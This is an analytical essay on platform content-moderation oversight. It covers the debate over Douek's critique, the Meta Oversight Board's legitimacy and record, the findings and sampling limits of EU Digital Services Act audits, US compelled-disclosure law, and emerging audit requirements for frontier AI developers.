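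Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argued in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that Douek's article exaggerated its novelty and that Douek had invented the "standard picture." Douek had drawn it from eight works, including one by Klonick, but none described moderation so crudely. For two decades, scholars had written about moderation as a changing system of people, software and outside pressures. Klonick also thought Douek had blamed scholars for lawmakers' fixation on famous cases, when the media and the lawmakers themselves were more likely responsible.

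Klonick may be right about the scholarship, but that would not weaken the case for Douek's remedies, because an old idea can still be good and lawmakers were in fact writing individual notices and appeals into law. Two of Klonick's other objections matter more for policy. She feared that presenting appeals and systemic reform as alternatives would endanger the procedural rights that campaigners had recently won. She also objected to putting a new government agency in charge of the least visible parts of moderation, with power to develop more specific mandates. Douek had raised a similar concern in her 2019 essay, that governments would use control over platforms to protect themselves.

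The Board's record supports Klonick's view that individual cases are valuable. Douek reports that the Board's early decisions depended on matters such as the translation of a single post, but that it gradually learned to use individual errors as clues to wider breakdowns. A complaint about one post can reveal a fault that no one thought to measure. An audit can then establish how common the fault is, so a regulator has good reason to keep both complaints and audits.

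### When legitimacy becomes the goal

In the 2024 article, Douek goes further and questions the aim of the whole exercise. Her 2019 essay was about whether decisions deserve respect, while the later article is about sociological legitimacy, which is whether people do respect an institution. The Board had plenty of it, at least among specialists. Newspapers covered its decisions much as they cover court rulings, legal databases included them, and prominent civil society groups submitted comments.

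Douek argues that seeking this kind of respect gave the Board the wrong incentives. Meta could ignore the Board's rulings at any time, so the Board needed enough public support that ignoring it would hurt Meta. To win that support, it had to look tough. But if it was too tough, Meta might stop cooperating, the Board would look weak, and its support would fall further. Suzanne Nossel, a Board member, said that "we can't be too tough, lest this experiment kind of fail on inception."

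Criticising Meta's procedures was safe for the Board because almost everyone favours clearer rules and fuller explanations, while any answer on Trump or COVID-19 would have angered millions of people. The Board could rebuke Meta and attract favourable headlines without settling the disputed question. Douek compares the Board to courts under authoritarian governments, which can keep some independence as long as they avoid the issues that matter most to the regime, and which make the regime look more respectable in return.

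This explanation fits the Board's behaviour, and Nossel's remark supports it, but the evidence does not rule out simpler ones. For example, part-time members from different legal traditions might write short, cautious opinions because they cannot agree on anything longer. The evidence of the Board's legitimacy is also narrow, because it comes from journalists, officials, academics and campaigners, not surveys of Meta's users. Douek concedes that legitimacy is hard to measure.

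When Meta reinstated Trump in 2023, after the long process before the Board, it seemed to receive no less criticism than Twitter and YouTube, which had restored his accounts abruptly and with little explanation. The formal process may have earned respect for the Board but not for Meta's decision. This casts some doubt on the 2019 hope that public reasons would make unpopular decisions easier to accept, and suggests that Meta got less for its money than the 2024 article sometimes implies.

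Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, saw a similar risk outside the Board. In Lawfare's *Content Moderation’s Legalism Problem* (2023), he wrote that critics such as Douek were right to want something better than "trust us", but that their demands carried risks as well as benefits. A platform that must justify every decision by a formal rule may write more rules without exercising better judgment.

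Laurence Helfer and Molly Land took a more hopeful view in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* (2023). They compared the Board to an international human rights tribunal and argued that it could be, and already had been, an important check on Meta. They thought it was uniquely placed to work out, case by case, how rules written for states apply to social media companies, and that human rights bodies might eventually borrow from its decisions. They also wanted Board members to write separate opinions, so that disagreements would help the law develop.

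Douek quotes Helfer and Land approvingly on the Board's potential and disagrees with them mainly about its record. Young tribunals often proceed cautiously until they have built authority, so three years may have been too short to judge the Board. But Helfer and Land's hope depends on the Board explaining its decisions and building on earlier ones, which it did not do in the warning screen cases.

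Douek still held public reasoning as an ideal, since the 2024 article faults the Board for doing too little of it. But she no longer expected an appeals body to provide it simply because its charter required published reasons. She also came to think that the benefits of extra procedure should be tested. Her older standard, that a decision should deserve respect, still applies after the critique, and whether an institution meets it doesn't depend on how popular the institution is.

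### The Board since January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta showed how much power it had kept by announcing broad policy changes without first asking the Board for a policy opinion. It ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, particularly in discussions of immigration and gender, and limited much of its automated enforcement to serious violations.

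The Board responded in April 2025, in a group of decisions that touched on the new rules. It criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and for not saying publicly whether it had assessed their effects on human rights, and it asked the company to study those effects. Its recommendations were again about process, and Meta was free to decline them.

The changes also showed why the Board's vagueness about its goals was a problem. Noah Feldman, the law professor who first proposed the Board to Facebook, had wanted a counterweight to censorship. Up to mid-2023, all but three of the Board's decisions overturning Meta had restored posts. By Feldman's standard, Meta's announcement could have done more in a day than the Board had done in four years. Someone who cared more about protecting people from abuse would have seen the announcement as a serious setback. The Board had never clearly said which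 goal it was pursuing, so its past decisions offered little basis for judging the new policy as a whole.

The Board's remit has nevertheless grown. Under the bylaws Douek examined, the Board could review decisions about accounts only if Meta referred them. In January 2026, the Board took up its first case about Meta permanently disabling an account, after Meta referred the case. This penalty affects users far more than the loss of one post.

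## Can outside audits check what technology companies say about themselves?

The Oversight Board could not inspect Meta's systems, and Meta gave it some misleading answers. The European Union gives outside auditors far more power. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest services to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to their data, staff and premises. Three rounds of audit reports have appeared since late 2024.

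### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires the audits for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, within limits that Zornetta (2026) describes in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

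For each legal duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to respond. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and proposes another remedy.

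Auditors must reach these conclusions with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty based on sufficient evidence. This requires them to affirm that the platform complied, whereas the weaker "limited assurance" would only require them to say they had found no sign of a material error. Booking.com objected that other industries generally reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative subjects, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024).

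Douek's model would check platforms mainly against their own published rules. DSA audits do some of this, because the law requires platforms to apply their terms of use diligently. Auditors also check whether platforms comply with any voluntary codes they have signed, such as the EU's code on hate speech. But many of the duties that auditors check come from the legislature, including a duty to assess and reduce the risks a service poses to elections, public health and fundamental rights. A company that faithfully enforced a bad rule could therefore pass Douek's test and fail a DSA audit. The drawback of the DSA's approach is that it gives a public authority more influence over how platforms treat lawful speech.

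### What the auditors found

The first 19 audits found errors in companies' published figures. Zornetta reports that Deloitte used Zalando's own methods and internal data but got different numbers from those in the online fashion retailer's transparency report. Booking.com had published inaccurate totals for government orders about illegal products. X had left out the error rates of its automated moderation. LinkedIn had not documented the systems behind its report, so its auditors could not tell whether the figures were right.

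This is good evidence that outsiders with access can check a company's numbers, which nobody could do with Facebook's hate speech figures in 2019. But an accurate count of removals does not show that the removals were correct. Few auditors made the easy check of comparing the transparency reports with the public EU database where platforms must log their moderation decisions.

In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms whose reports appeared on time received negative overall opinions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. The conclusions on individual duties look much better in an analysis by KPMG (2026), which itself audits several platforms:

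| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible because one failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, which also makes that opinion a poor way to compare platforms. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion, including some of the most disputed ones. The improvement may be real, but it does not establish that platforms moderated better.

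The third round came out in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet built an AI search tool to help people use them. Without such help, audit reports could become another form of what Douek called transparency theater.

### How closely the auditors looked

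In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) compared how the first audit reports and the platforms' own risk assessments described their samples. Among the auditors, EY gave the most detail. It tested 25 items from any population larger than 250, and 10 percent of any smaller population, with a minimum of five items. If it found a problem in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items. KPMG said it took larger random samples where the risk was higher. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models without saying which ones.

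A sample of 25 can show that a procedure has broken down, but it can't measure precisely how often a working procedure fails. If a platform left the required explanation out of 5 percent of its removal notices, a random sample of 25 would contain no faulty notices about 28 percent of the time. Even if all 25 notices are fine, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. For a platform that removes four million posts, that is about 450,000 faulty notices. If a sample of 1,000 contained no faulty notices, the upper limit would fall to 0.3 percent.

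Sekwenz and colleagues recommend separate samples for different risks, countries and languages. At least two people would judge each post against written legal criteria, and a panel of experts would settle disagreements. This would cost more than testing 25 items, but it could show how often moderators make the right decision.

Larger samples would not help if auditors test different things. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling minors for advertising, and not using sensitive personal data to target advertisements.

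The ban on profiling minors applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. Meta's auditors relied on users' stated ages, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed that the platform distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure and did not explain their method.

To check recommendations, YouTube's auditors compared the system's output before and after a user changed the settings. Meta's auditors checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they lacked evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. This gives auditors who want to please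 a client a reason to be less candid. The study covers only four reports, without their confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more than they published.

Solarova and colleagues would add tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts with the same interests pose as people aged 14–17 or 18–25 and watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days. Researchers compare the advertisements each group saw, so they can observe what the system does instead of relying on company documents. But Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated behaviour is artificial and that current studies are hard to replicate. They would also conclude that a platform profiles minors if minors did not see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults, although a small test could easily miss a real difference.

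### The auditors' incentives

Before the first reports appeared, Terzis and colleagues predicted that large accounting firms would turn the audits into another routine service. The same firm can audit a platform's accounts and its DSA compliance, so a harsh report could put its other work for the platform at risk. The platform also proposes the benchmarks. An auditor who dislikes them will probably just add comments to a positive conclusion, and platforms may look for auditors with easier standards. Auditors are also allowed to decline to judge something if they explain why they could not audit it. Terzis and colleagues expected them to do this to avoid difficult questions about a platform's effects on society.

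Events at X fit these predictions. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that three of the four largest accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X hired FTI Consulting, the only auditor to issue negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. One of FTI's criticisms was that X had not considered the dangers of its policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people.

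X refused to follow those recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. BDO withheld such conclusions for X, as other firms had done for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round.

The industry group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. That justifies caution about a final verdict, but an auditor could still report what it found. The firms' reply on standards is stronger. Zornetta notes that major auditing firms warned the Commission that letting auditors define the criteria would make results harder to compare and could weaken auditors' independence. The Commission left the criteria open anyway, to allow good practices to develop.

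The 19 negative opinions in the second round are also strong evidence that auditors don't simply approve whoever pays them. They seem willing to report missing documents and failed procedures, but less willing to judge whether a platform has dealt with a serious danger. Liberties, a civil liberties group, found no meaningful change between the first two rounds in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections.

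### Researchers' access to data

Independent researchers can check platforms without being hired or paid by them. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) distinguish these researchers from contracted auditors, who may cater to their clients' interests. The DSA lets researchers study platforms' public data, and approved researchers can also request internal data. The Commission adopted detailed rules for internal data access in July 2025.

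Outside tests can catch false claims that a review of documents would miss. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. FTI, X's toughest auditor, had concluded in 2024 that X complied with its duty to provide this access, although the Commission had already issued preliminary findings against the company. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data.

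### Compelled disclosure in the United States

The First Amendment makes this kind of checking harder in the United States because it also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more lenient about ordinary commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement serves a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome. It is disputed whether information about content moderation fits that description.

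In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate content and required them to explain removals to users. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority said that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be protected expression, and that Texas could not impose its preferred balance of views. It told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations unduly burdened that expression. The Court did not decide whether a state may require general transparency reports or audits.

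Two months later, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The law required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how often they acted on such posts. The court reasoned that these definitions express opinions on contested issues, so it applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. In February 2025, California settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions, but platforms still had to publish their terms of service. X sued over a similar New York law that June.

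A law closer to Douek's model would let each company report under its own categories. Such a law might be easier to defend because no company would have to take a position on a term the state had chosen, though the California ruling does not settle the question.

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that users and voters cannot judge rules they cannot see or rely on figures that nobody checks. The errors in the European reports show that unchecked figures are a real problem. Opponents argue that officials can use demands for information to pressure companies. In January 2021, days after Twitter banned Donald Trump, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton demanded internal documents about its moderation. Twitter sued, alleging retaliation. An appeals court rejected the suit as premature in 2022 because Paxton had not yet tried to enforce the demand.

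Douek's distrust of government motives therefore also applies to the regulation of process, which her model relies on. An official who asks why a platform punished an ally can influence its next decision without changing any rule. Asking every company the same questions on a fixed schedule would reduce this danger. The DSA's yearly audits do this to some extent, but the Commission still chooses whom to investigate. Albert warned that Trump administration officials could cite even a fine for procedural failings as evidence of censorship.

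### Audits of AI developers

Lawmakers are introducing similar checks for companies that develop advanced AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit serious risks. New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

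Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards exist. The first rounds of DSA audits suggest that this sequence will make the results hard to compare.

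The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, which brings extra duties from the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

The state laws are structured like Douek's proposal, although she does not make the comparison. A company writes and publishes its own rules, and the law requires it to follow them or lets outsiders check that it does. But Douek left the rules to companies mainly because she considered governments dangerous judges of speech, and that reason does not apply to most safety claims. Whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, is largely a question of fact. Governments already set binding safety standards for aircraft and medicines without deciding what people may say.

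The case for letting AI developers write their own safety rules therefore needs other grounds, such as their technical knowledge or how fast the technology changes. Douek's concern still applies when a safety rule governs what a chatbot may say about politics. For dangers such as biological weapons, a government has much less reason to limit itself to checking whether a company kept its promises. It could also set minimum requirements for what those promises contain.
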